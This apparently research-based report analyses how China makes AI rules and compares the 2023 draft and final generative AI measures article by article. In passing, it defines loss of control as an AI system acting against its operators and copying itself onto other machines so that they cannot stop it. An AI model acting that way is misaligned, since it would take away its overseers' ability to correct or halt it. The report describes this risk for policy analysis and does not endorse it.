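# Forecasting Chinese Frontier AI Safety Regulation from Its Rulemaking Patterns

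## Who makes China's AI rules, and what counts as a rule?

China regulates AI through separate rules, each for a particular kind of service, and has no general AI statute. Since 2021 its regulators have issued binding rules on the algorithms that pick what people see online, synthetic images and voices, chatbots and other generative AI, labels for AI-made content and, in 2026, AI companions. As far as outside observers can tell, no binding rule deals specifically with the gravest dangers of the most capable models, such as help with making a biological weapon. Forecasters therefore have no direct precedent for such a rule, and must judge whether it will come and what it would look like from how Chinese agencies made their other rules. This takes some knowledge of which documents bind companies and which bodies write them.

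Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the set changes with every major release. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, judges that China's AI capabilities "now genuinely compete at the global frontier". A recent Chinese candidate is GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Zhipu. In September 2026, *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, covered the model's staged release.

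Frontier risks are the severe harms that such models might cause or help people to cause. One is help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. For example, a model might guide someone with little laboratory training through the synthesis of a nerve agent. The Chinese government's arms control white paper of November 2025 described the risks from AI combined with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Another frontier risk is large cyberattacks. A model might find an unknown flaw in the software of a power grid and write the code to exploit it. A third is loss of control, which means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, perhaps because it has copied itself onto other machines.

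### The ladder of instruments

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer lists dozens of Chinese documents that bear on AI, many of which do not bind companies. The table below ranks the main kinds roughly by the standing of the issuer. This order does not quite match their legal force, since a company can ignore a policy opinion more safely than a mandatory standard.

| Instrument | Who issues it | AI example | Is breach punishable? |
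|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, with an AI clause since 1 January 2026 | Yes, with any kind of penalty |
| Administrative regulation | State Council (the cabinet) | Regulation on Network Data Security Management, with a duty to secure AI training data | Yes, short of detention |
| Departmental measures | Ministries and agencies, alone or jointly | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Yes, but with weak penalties of their own |
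| Policy opinions | Party centre, State Council or ministries | "AI+" opinions, August 2025 | No |
| Mandatory national standard | State Council, or a body it authorises | Labelling methods for AI-generated content, 2025 | Yes, through other laws |
| Recommended national standard | The national standards administration | Basic security requirements for generative AI services | Not by itself |
| Technical guidance | Standards committees such as TC260 | Safety Governance Framework | No |

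China's Administrative Penalty Law limits the penalties that each kind of rule can create. A statute can create any penalty, and the State Council can create any except those that restrict personal freedom. Where no higher law covers a matter, a ministry can create only warnings, public criticism and modest fines. State Council guidance from 2021 generally caps these fines at 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 US dollars), a trivial sum for a company that trains frontier models. Departmental measures get around the cap by relying on penalties in higher laws. Under the Interim Measures, as the law firm White & Case explains, regulators punish violations in accordance with other laws. One of these, the Personal Information Protection Law, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual revenue. That law covers misuse of personal data, but a future duty to test models for knowledge of bioweapons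 would have no equally obvious statute to supply penalties.

Besides issuing fines, regulators can remove products. They took down more than 3,500 AI products during the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified again in 2026, mainly because of the labelling rules and new sector-specific rules.

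In China, a non-binding technical document can shape what AI developers must do in more detail than a national law. The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* finds no detailed compliance obligations in it, though the clause gives later rules a statutory basis. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* also finds no new legal requirements. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Concordia AI researcher Ng (2024) described a technical document that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued in February 2024. It was not binding, but the safety self-assessments that developers had to submit to the regulator before launch largely followed it.

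Policy opinions direct officials more than firms. The "AI+" opinions directed the whole government to spread AI through the economy. In 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the planning commission and others issued a document on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own (analysed in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*). The newest example is still a draft, on which the National Data Administration asked for comments on 26 November 2026, according to Legal Daily's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026). Its twelve measures on data for AI cover, among other things, the lawful use of data in training and liability when data changes hands.

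Companies' voluntary promises rank below all the official instruments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Chinese developers renewed a set of safety commitments in 2025, though DeepSeek, a prominent developer, did not take part. It adds that none of the Chinese signatories of an earlier international pledge, made in Seoul, had fulfilled it.

Even specialists confuse the legal ranks of these documents. White & Case call the Interim Measures an "administrative regulation", a term that Chinese law reserves for the State Council's own rules, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer include several CAC measures in a list of TC260 standards. A forecaster who counts past "regulations" from such summaries will combine documents of different legal rank.

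### The bodies behind the texts

Each body's aims must partly be inferred from its mandate, its officials' statements and the documents it has signed. The CAC's aims are the clearest. It is both a state agency and an office of the Communist Party, and its core business is controlling online content. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, found that the CAC led the first wave of AI rules by putting its concerns before the Party's top bodies, writing the drafts and then bringing in other agencies. Sheehan doubted that it could keep this lead once regulation moved on to subjects such as frontier research. So far it has remained at the centre, and its interests have widened well beyond online content. Concordia AI's newsletter reported that in September 2026 the CAC flagged risks from loss of control and from AI in biology.

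The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is responsible for the technology industry and wants it to grow. It can draw on technical staff at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank it supervises, whose experts have worked closely with the CAC. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported on a state-led project in the ministry's field to build a benchmark for testing large models.

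The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission, also focuses mainly on growth, but from the perspective of national strategy. It signed the Interim Measures but neither of the two earlier rules on algorithms and synthetic content. It also hosts the office that reviews foreign investment on security grounds, which in 2026 blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI agent company. In November 2026, an NDRC official promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and to build safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

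The Ministry of Science and Technology focuses mainly on research and research ethics. It played a large part in China's 2017 AI plan and the ethical principles that followed, but became less prominent when the CAC began to regulate online services. Sheehan expected it to regain prominence as rules extended to model training, and it did sign the Interim Measures.

Two security agencies influence AI rules. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, co-signed all three of the CAC's main AI rules between 2021 and 2023. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, has been less visible in rulemaking. But China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that its minister, Chen Yixin, called in September 2026 for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Officials presented the third version of TC260's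 Safety Governance Framework that same month at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260 cannot punish anyone, but it turns broad duties into tests and checklists that engineers can apply.

The Party leadership sits above all of them. In 2023, Sheehan saw no sign that Xi Jinping was managing AI rules in detail. Xi set the direction, for instance by asking in 2018 for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, and left the rest to others. He may now be getting more involved, since in July 2026 he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's largest AI gathering, for the first time. The leadership's priorities also shift. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Party reasserted control over technology companies until 2022, relaxed it until early 2025 to help the economy, and has faced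 a less settled period since DeepSeek's breakthrough. How strict regulators can be depends a good deal on whether the leadership is putting control or growth first.

Overlapping claims among so many bodies can slow rulemaking. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written to prepare for talks between China and the United States, also lists the foreign ministry and the army among the bodies involved. It warns that bodies with formal authority often lack the expertise to evaluate frontier models. That lack hardly mattered for content rules, but a rule on bioweapons knowledge in a model would need officials, or laboratories they trust, who can test for it.

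### How a departmental rule comes about

Most binding AI rules are departmental measures, and they have come about in similar ways. A subject reaches the agenda when an event worries the leadership. In 2017 the worry was ByteDance's news apps, which let algorithms decide what users read and so weakened the Party's hold on public debate. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee issued an outline on the rule of law. According to Sheehan, it was the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Less than nine months later, the CAC had drafted rules on recommendation algorithms.

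The agenda for higher-level instruments is public, and its wording matters. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) summarises the State Council's 2026 plan as accelerating comprehensive AI legislation. The chairman of the legislature, which would have to pass the law, made a weaker promise to step up research on the subject, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026).

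The next stage is expert work, for which the CAC borrows scholars from think tanks attached to other ministries. Companies also try to influence the vocabulary. Tencent, one of China's largest technology firms, popularised "deep synthesis" as a neutral alternative to "deepfakes", and the 2022 rule has the phrase in its title.

The CAC then publishes a draft for comment, usually for about a month. Its draft on digital avatars, for example, came out on 3 April 2026 and was open for comment until 6 May, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Agencies then negotiate over the text in private. Some join as co-signatories, which gives them a stake in the rule and adds their enforcement powers to the CAC's. The CAC alone issued the generative AI draft in April 2023, but seven bodies issued the final version. Outsiders can compare the two published texts but can rarely tell who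 asked for which change.

Moving from draft to final text took four months for the recommendation algorithm rules, ten for deep synthesis and three for generative AI. The rule on AI companions was a draft in December 2025, became final on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Companies had about five weeks to prepare for the Interim Measures on generative AI and nearly six months for the labelling rules of March 2025.

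Standards fill in the details, sometimes at once and sometimes much later. The labelling measures came with a mandatory standard on methods, and TC260 added separate guides for text, image, audio and video files.

A ministry's draft can become something other than a ministry rule. In July 2021 the science ministry published a draft on the ethics of science and technology, and in March 2022 the Central Committee and the State Council issued the final document. This gave the text higher political rank, but as a policy opinion it carried no penalties.

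### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so translators into English have to choose. "AI safety" makes many readers think of accidents and loss of control, while "AI security" suggests hackers, leaked data or threats to the state. When Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the legislature, gave a press conference in October 2025 on the amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) used "safety" in its headline, while China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025) referred to "security risks". Legal translations also differ. DLA Piper uses "safety oversight" in the final clause, where Legal 500 has "security supervision". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer translates the title of TC260's framework both ways on the same page. ChinAI, a newsletter of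 translations, uses "safety/security".

The best guide to what *anquan* means in a document is the list of harms the document names and what it groups them with. Not every mention of the word refers to frontier risks. For example, the benchmark that Chen described as an AI safety project addresses data leaks and false answers, neither of which is a frontier risk. But some texts do deal with catastrophe, and readers who treat *anquan* as a euphemism for censorship will overlook them. In July 2024 a meeting of the Party's Central Committee called for a system of AI *anquan* oversight, a phrase that is ambiguous by itself. Ng took it as a strong signal about severe risks because the official study materials, which Xi co-edited, placed the subject beside biological security and natural disasters.

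## What changed between the draft and final generative AI rules of 2023?

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services govern chatbots, image generators and similar services in China. The CAC released a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. Seven agencies issued the final text on 10 July. It was published on 13 July and took effect on 15 August. The final text is less strict with companies on most points, but it adds a few duties and keeps the draft's controls on political content almost intact.

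DigiChina, a Stanford University project, published an English translation of the draft (*Translation*, 2023), and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the final text in English (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Commentaries often get article numbers wrong. For example, *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023) places the draft's security assessment in Article 11, but it is in Article 6. The article numbers below follow the Chinese originals.

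| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China | Art. 2: services to the public in mainland China; research and internal use fall outside |
| Training data | Art. 7: provider answers for lawful sources and must be able to guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Art. 7: provider must use data and base models with lawful sources, and take "effective measures" to improve data quality |
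| Accuracy of output | Art. 4(4): content must be true and accurate | Art. 4(5): provider takes effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Security assessment and filing | Art. 6: all services to the public, before launch | Art. 17: only services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people; no stated time |
| Bad output | Art. 15: filter it, and retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Art. 14: promptly stop and remove illegal content, retrain, and report to the authorities; no deadline for retraining |
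| Real-name checks | Art. 9: provider must require users' real identities | No such duty; Art. 9 requires a service agreement with registered users |
| User profiling | Art. 11: banned | Art. 11: no ban, but provider may not collect unnecessary personal information |
| Overreliance and addiction | Art. 10: provider must guard all users | Art. 10: provider must guard minors |
| Fines | Art. 20: 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no higher law supplies a penalty | Art. 21: no fine of its own |
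| Foreign services | No separate clause | Art. 20: CAC can have other bodies act against services that break the rules |
| Banned content | Art. 4(1): content must reflect core socialist values | Art. 4(1): provider and user must uphold core socialist values |
| Responsibility for content | Art. 5: provider answers as producer | Art. 9: provider answers as producer |
| Support for the industry | Art. 3: one sentence | Arts. 3, 5 and 6: a principle and a list of measures |
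| Issuing bodies | CAC | CAC and six others |

Counting the changed articles would exaggerate the extent of the revision. Cai Peng, a lawyer at Zhong Lun, compared the Chinese texts side by side in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023) and marked a change in every row, but many of the changes only affect wording. For example, the final rules kept the duty to label images and video, changing little more than the word order. Five articles of the final text (3, 5, 16, 20 and 23) have no counterpart in the draft.

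### Which activities and services the rule covers

The best-known change is an exemption in Article 2 that the draft did not contain. The Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

How much the exemption for developers with no public service changed depends on how one reads the draft. DigiChina's translation applies the draft to "the research, development, and use of products" and, separately, to services for the public. On that reading, the CAC first claimed power over all generative AI research in China and then gave it up. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) calls this translation misleading and reads the draft as covering development and use only where someone served the public. A laboratory with no public product would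 then have been outside the rule all along. The Chinese grammar favours this second reading. But the draft left "the public" undefined, so a company that licensed a model to one client for in-house use could not tell whether the rule applied to it. The exemption therefore certainly made companies legally safer, but it is less certain that regulators gave up a power they had meant to claim. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), of the law firm Han Kun, saw the exemption as a larger change, writing that it "greatly reduces the compliance burden at the model development stage".

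It was unusual for the CAC to limit the rules to public services. Its earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis apply whether the customer is a business or a member of the public, as Sun and Zeng note in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. The exemption for research and internal use was still in place in April 2026, according to a survey of the rules by Han Kun lawyers, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. The survey also describes a separate rule on ethics review, in force since March 2026, that does cover companies' AI research.

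The final rules also required fewer services to undergo a security assessment, a review of a service's risks for the regulator. Under the draft, everyone who used generative AI to serve the public had to submit an assessment to the CAC and file the algorithm, both before launch. Article 17 of the final text limits both duties to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023) nevertheless calls this change a tightening, and Sun and Zeng's comparison presents the assessment as a counterweight to softer penalties, although their earlier analysis had listed it among the draft's duties.

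In practice the reduction was probably small. The Interim Measures do not define the key phrase, so lawyers borrow a list from a 2018 rule on internet services, which includes forums, chat rooms, short video, livestreaming and mini-programs. In its first analysis of the assessment, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), Han Kun advised companies to read the phrase broadly. A service might qualify if its audience was fairly open and unspecified, or if users could post or comment. Almost any chatbot open to the public fits that description. A specialised tool for a closed group of professionals has a stronger case for exemption.

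Several smaller duties also narrowed. The duty to prevent overreliance and addiction, which covered all users in the draft, covers only minors in the final rules. The draft required providers to cut off users who broke the law or violated business ethics or social morality, and its examples included spam and malicious software. Article 14 of the final text covers only illegal activity. The definition of generative AI narrowed too, from systems based on "algorithms, models, or rules" to models and related technologies.

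The final rules dropped the real-name check. Jia and Wang concluded that people could now technically use such services anonymously, but Duan and colleagues noted that a provider of internet information services might still have to verify identities under other rules. Those other rules may soon become stricter. Mok (2026), in *Cyberspace Administration of China, Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services*, summarises a July 2026 draft revision that would require providers to verify users' account information dynamically.

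### From guaranteeing results to making an effort

Article 7 of the draft required providers to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. Developers gather much of their data from the open web, so no one could honestly give this guarantee. Read literally, the rule would have put a provider in breach for a single false page. The final Article 7 requires effective measures to improve data quality, so a provider with false pages in its data breaks the rule only if it did too little about them.

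The rule on output changed in the same way. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate. Article 4(5) of the final version instead requires the provider to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make its output more accurate and reliable and the service more transparent. Lawyers call this a move from a duty of result to a duty of conduct. Regulators have a good deal of discretion under the new wording, because the Interim Measures do not specify which measures count as effective. Standards can supply some of that detail. One on basic safety requirements for generative AI services took effect on 1 November 2025, and *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates it.

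Article 7(1) of the final rules still requires data with lawful sources, and extends the requirement to the base model, meaning the existing model on which a company builds its own. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) says the final text removed the draft's language on providers' responsibility for lawful data sources, but this is true only of the exact sentence. The extension to base models could matter for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them. Commenting on the draft, Sun and Zeng noted that many such models come without a full account of their training data, which makes it hard for a company building on one to prove much about its origins.

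The rules on user data also loosened. The draft banned providers from profiling users based on their input and from sharing that input with others. The final rules dropped the ban on profiling and banned only unlawful sharing. Duan and colleagues expected these changes to give providers more room to improve their models with user input.

### The deadline, the fine and foreign services

Article 15 set the draft's only fixed deadline for a technical repair. When a provider found non-compliant output, or a user reported it, the provider had to filter it and, within three months, prevent the model from producing it again through retraining or similar means. The final Article 14 drops the deadline but still requires the provider to correct the fault by measures such as further training. Sun and Zeng's comparison overstates the change by suggesting that only the duties to stop and remove the content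 remain.

Article 14 also narrowed what triggers the duty. In the draft, the duty applied to any output that did not conform to the rule, including untrue output. In the final version it applies to illegal content, so an ordinary factual mistake no longer triggers it. But the provider must report illegal content to the authorities, which the draft did not require, and must keep records when users break the law.

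The final rules also dropped a second time limit, which drew less attention. The draft required providers to complete the assessment and filing before launch, as Jia and Wang observed, but Article 17 of the final rules does not specify when to do either. It refers to the 2021 algorithm rules, which require a provider to file within ten working days of starting the service. The text therefore allows a company to launch first, although in practice filing became a condition for launching many public services.

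The final Article 21 drops the draft's maximum fine of 100,000 yuan and the power to order a permanent end to the service. The fine was no more than the usual ceiling for a ministry's rule. Authorities can still impose heavier penalties than the fine by suspending a service under the Interim Measures or punishing a provider under higher laws. The final text adds the law on scientific and technological progress to those laws.

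The final text is tougher on foreign services. The draft arguably already covered them, since it applied to services for the public in mainland China wherever the provider was. Article 20 adds a means of enforcement. The CAC notifies the relevant bodies, which take "technical measures and other necessary measures" and so can block the service. A Chinese company that builds a foreign model into its own public product must itself comply, and Duan and colleagues warn that authorities can punish it under Article 21. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator had already announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. According to Han Kun's 2023 analysis, the operator cited the licensing requirements for deep synthesis.

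### What the final text added

The final rule added the word "interim" to the title, which Slaughter and May took as a sign that regulators might update the rule further. More than three years later, regulators are still applying it under the same title. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records that the CAC listed 72 newly filed services and 49 newly registered applications on 13 May 2026. The word "interim" is therefore weak evidence of how soon a replacement will come.

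Article 3 commits the state to giving equal weight to development and security, and to "tolerant and cautious" supervision by category and grade, under which regulators treat services differently according to their type and risk. Article 16 requires the competent authorities to write the corresponding rules or guidelines but doesn't define the grades. Cai and Zhu (2023), in *Comparative analysis of the 'Interim Administrative Provisions'*, expected each industry's regulator to set its own categories. Duan and colleagues thought the European Union's draft AI Act might have influenced the clause on graded supervision, and that the clause would let regulators set stricter terms for certain high-risk services. Although the clause was part of a general softening, officials could cite it to justify a stricter grade for frontier models, provided that these reach the public.

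Article 6 expands a brief statement of support for innovation into something closer to industrial policy. The state will promote sharing computing power and using it more efficiently, build platforms for public training data, and open up government-held data in an orderly way. (The AGORA text has "algorithm resources" where the Chinese means computing power.) These provisions direct officials but give companies no right to any particular chip or dataset.

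The NDRC, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator joined the CAC in issuing the final text. According to the order introducing the official Chinese text, the CAC approved the measures at an internal meeting on 23 May, only 13 days after comments closed, and the other six bodies gave their consent. The final wording reflects the larger group. The draft's Article 7 required training data to meet any further requirements set by the CAC, while the final version refers to requirements set by the "relevant departments in charge". Article 16 names eight fields of government that will supervise generative AI, each within its own duties, but the CAC alone kept the power over foreign services.

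The final rules also gave users and officials duties. Article 4 now binds users as well as providers, and providers must sign agreements with registered users setting out each side's rights and obligations. Cai and Zhu thought companies could use these agreements to pass on some compliance risk. Officials who take part in assessments and inspections must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential. That protection may have made inspections easier for companies to accept, since Article 19 requires companies to explain the sources, scale and types of their training data and how their algorithms work.

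### What stayed in place

The final rules, which took effect in August 2023, kept the April draft's ban on political content, so companies could not count on any more political freedom for their chatbots. Both versions forbid content that incites subversion, separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system, that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or that is violent or obscene. The final text drops a vague phrase about content that "may upset economic order or social order" and ties the list to content that existing laws prohibit. It also adds harm to national security and to the nation's image.

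Providers also remained responsible for what their models generate. The draft treated them as the "producer" of that content, a term new to Chinese law. The final Article 9 instead uses "online information content producer", a category from a 2019 rule. Sun and Zeng find this somewhat clearer but an awkward fit, because the user's prompt triggers each piece of content. Because the same article makes the provider responsible, the service agreement cannot shift the whole burden to the user.

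The final rules also kept the filing requirement for services covered by Article 17. Providers still had to label generated content, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information in training data, and write rules for the people who label data.

Neither the draft nor the final text mentions biological weapons, chemical weapons, or loss of control. The draft came closest to a frontier risk in its reference to users writing malicious software, which the final text replaced with a reference to illegal activity in general. The official Q&A on the final text, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, justifies the rules by citing false information, violations of personal information rights, data security problems, and bias and discrimination.

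### One company under both texts

A company in Hangzhou might train a language model, test it with its own staff, sell it to businesses, and finally release a chatbot to the public.

**Training.** If the draft covered research as such, the company would have had to guarantee its data and write compliant labelling rules from the first day. On Sun and Zeng's reading, it would have had no obligations under the draft yet, but with a public chatbot planned, it would have been unwise to collect data that could not meet Article 7 later. The final text exempts the company at this stage, though other laws on data and copyright still apply. The exemption is limited for a company that plans a public service, because Article 7 governs how providers carry out pre-training and makes no exception for data they used before opening the service. Once the chatbot opens, regulators can presumably ask about the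 data behind it.

The draft was also ambiguous about whether it covered in-house testing, while the final text exempts trials among employees. A company that then invites outsiders may lose the exemption before any official launch. Han Kun warned in a 2023 analysis that a closed or invitation-only test can count as a service to the public once enough people take part.

**Sales to businesses.** A steelmaker might use the model to summarise maintenance reports, while a bank might connect it to a customer help line. The draft counted anyone who let others generate content through a programming interface as a provider, and because it didn't define "public", it was unclear whether even the steelmaker's use was covered. The final text exempts the steelmaker's internal use. Sun and Zeng also cite an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that favours such internal use and supply between businesses.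 The bank's help line probably serves the public, which would give the bank a provider's duties. The Hangzhou company may share them, because Article 22 also counts those who supply a service through a programming interface as providers. The filing system later adapted to these supply chains. Guangzhou's filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes a separate registration for public services that call a model someone else has already filed.

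Both the draft and the final rules apply in full to a public chatbot, and they differ mainly in how much they require. The draft required the company to complete an assessment and filing before launch, verify every user's real name, protect all users from overreliance and avoid profiling them. The final rules still require the assessment and filing, because an open chatbot almost certainly counts as able to shape opinion. The company must also sign agreements with registered users, protect minors from overreliance and label images and video.

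The final text demands less of companies than the draft when a chatbot makes a factual error. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for the opening of a railway, the draft treats this as untrue content, and the company has three months to filter it out and retrain the model to prevent it. Under the final text the error is not illegal, and the company has only a general duty to take effective measures to improve accuracy. If the chatbot writes an appeal for separatism, both versions hold the company responsible and require it to stop the output and correct the model, but the final text also requires it to report the incident.

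Suppose a company's model can help someone make a nerve agent. The Interim Measures don't require the company to test for this ability or report it while it keeps the model in-house or sells it only for customers' internal use. Even when the company launches the model to the public, it has no duty specific to such dangers, though it must deal with illegal content and illegal use once it discovers them.

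### Four kinds of change

The revisions to what the draft asked of companies fall into four groups.

| Kind | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Exemption for research and internal use; assessment and filing only for services that can shape opinion or mobilise people; overreliance duty only for minors; corrective duty only for illegal content; no real-name check or profiling ban |
| Weaker standard of care | Effective measures in place of guaranteed data quality; effective measures in place of true and accurate output; a choice of responses to misuse, from a warning to termination, in place of compulsory suspension or termination |
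| Removed deadline or penalty | No three-month limit for retraining; no requirement to assess and file before launch; no fine of up to 100,000 yuan; no power to end a service permanently |
| Unchanged core | Ban on content against core socialist values; provider's responsibility as producer; filing for opinion-shaping services; labelling; lawful data sources; regulators' access to information about training data |

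Some of these placements are debatable. The real-name check and the profiling ban were deleted, but they are listed under narrower scope because the Interim Measures no longer cover those subjects, though other laws may. Filing appears in three rows because the duty survived, but it applies to fewer services and the final text no longer requires it before launch. The clause on foreign services, the duty to report illegal content, and the requirement of a lawfully sourced base model fit none of the four groups. They are new burdens, so they weaken the 2023 revision as evidence that drafts soften.

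## Why did the 2023 text change, and what does research on Chinese policymaking say?

The CAC did not publish the comments on its April 2023 draft or explain its revisions clause by clause, so outsiders have to infer its reasons from the two texts, the dates and the list of agencies that signed. At least five explanations are possible, and several could be true together. A forecast depends on which mattered most. If companies' objections softened the rule, a frontier safety rule that companies dislike should be softened too. If the weak economy of 2023 was responsible, a similar draft might pass almost unchanged in a better year.

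### Five explanations of the changes

The simplest explanation is that the CAC listened to its critics. Duan and colleagues wrote that the agencies had substantially revised the rules in response to public feedback. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) likewise named consultation with industry as the likely reason for the lighter burden. The most specific evidence comes from Sun and Zeng, who reported while the CAC was still considering the comments that seven Chinese scholars wanted to limit the security assessment to services that really could sway opinion or mobilise people. Company representatives and lawyers also doubted that anyone could guarantee the truth of data from the open internet. The final text largely met both objections.

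A change that matches a request may still have had another cause. The CAC's 2021 and 2022 rules already contained the limit that the scholars proposed, since they require registration only for algorithms with that kind of influence. Officials could have copied it from their own earlier work. They also had little time to study submissions, because the CAC approved the measures internally 13 days after comments closed.

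Bargaining among agencies is the second possible explanation. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) reconstructs the order of consultation for the 2021 and 2022 rules. A bureau inside the CAC drafted the text and sent it to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries, before the CAC published it for public comment. A revised version then went to the ministries again. In 2021, this last round seems to have changed the rule on recommendation algorithms. The final version added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices or unfair competition, and China's antitrust authority joined as a signatory. Sheehan thinks the clause most likely came from that authority.

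The 2023 text contains a similar sign of the science ministry's influence. It cites the law on scientific and technological progress, which that ministry oversees and the April draft did not mention. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang (2024) interprets the final version as a compromise after intense negotiations, in which officials who wanted AI to grow prevailed over those who wanted strict control. She regards the science ministry, the industry ministry and the planning commission as counterweights to the CAC. The China Project agrees, and cites as evidence that the planning commission and the science ministry are listed above the industry and police ministries among the issuers. This is weak evidence, because Chinese documents normally list ministries in a fixed order of protocol.

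If the other ministries saw the draft before April, as the earlier procedure suggests, it is odd that they did not soften it then. Perhaps the CAC shortened this early round of consultation, since Sheehan describes the 2023 process as similar to the previous ones but much faster. He also notes that the CAC's Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law seems to have drafted the 2021 and 2022 rules, while its Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau seems to have drafted the generative AI rules. Each bureau consults its own circle of experts, so the latter bureau may have heard less from people who would have called the data guarantee impossible. Alternatively, the ministries that favoured growth may have had more influence in June than in March because the economy was getting worse.

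The third explanation is economic. Youth unemployment passed 20 percent in June 2023, and the campaign against technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had wiped more than a trillion dollars off their market value. Zhang argues that the leadership urgently needed to restore investors' confidence. Jia and Wang pointed out that the final rules appeared on 13 July, a day after Premier Li Qiang met the large internet companies and encouraged them. The meeting cannot have changed the text, which the agencies had issued on 10 July, so at most the two were parts of the same policy. Better evidence came in September 2023, when the CAC proposed relaxing its restrictions on sending data abroad after many complaints from business. A wish to reassure investors explains both decisions, while competition over chatbots hardly explains the second.

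Fear of falling behind the United States would have pushed in the same direction. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes support for innovation as an economic and political requirement, given the rivalry between the two countries. Zhang adds that American limits on chip exports made strict regulation less attractive, and quotes a Chinese legal scholar's view that "the failure to develop AI is the biggest threat to our national security". This explanation fits the new clauses on sharing computing power and opening up public training data particularly well, since Chinese developers were short of advanced chips and Chinese-language text. It explains less well why the agencies also dropped the real-name check.

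Finally, the CAC may have asked for more than it wanted so that it could make concessions later. The demand to guarantee that training data was true, which nobody could meet, looks like an example. But the evidence is circumstantial, and haste could also explain it. Asia Society calls the April draft a "makeshift effort" to assert control while many firms were entering the market. The CAC had hurried before. In August 2019, a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and by November the CAC had issued a rule that covered deepfakes. Sheehan judges that the CAC sacrificed precision for speed in this rule, although some of the vagueness may have been intentional.

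The table sets out what could separate the five explanations.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | Clauses that critics attacked change, and the rest mostly stay | The data guarantee and the scope of the assessment changed, but providers also got a new duty to report illegal content |
| Bargaining | New clauses match the signatories' mandates; rules that the CAC issues alone change less | The science law and the support for industry match; there is no public record of who asked for them |
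| Weak economy | Rules on unrelated subjects soften at the same time, and drafts soften less in good years | The CAC moved to ease data exports two months later |
| Rivalry with the United States | Relief is concentrated on research, training and computing power | Research gained an exemption, but consumer services gained relief too |
| Strict opening bid | CAC drafts ask for too much in good and bad years alike | One rule cannot show this, and the 2021 rule gained an antitrust duty after its draft |

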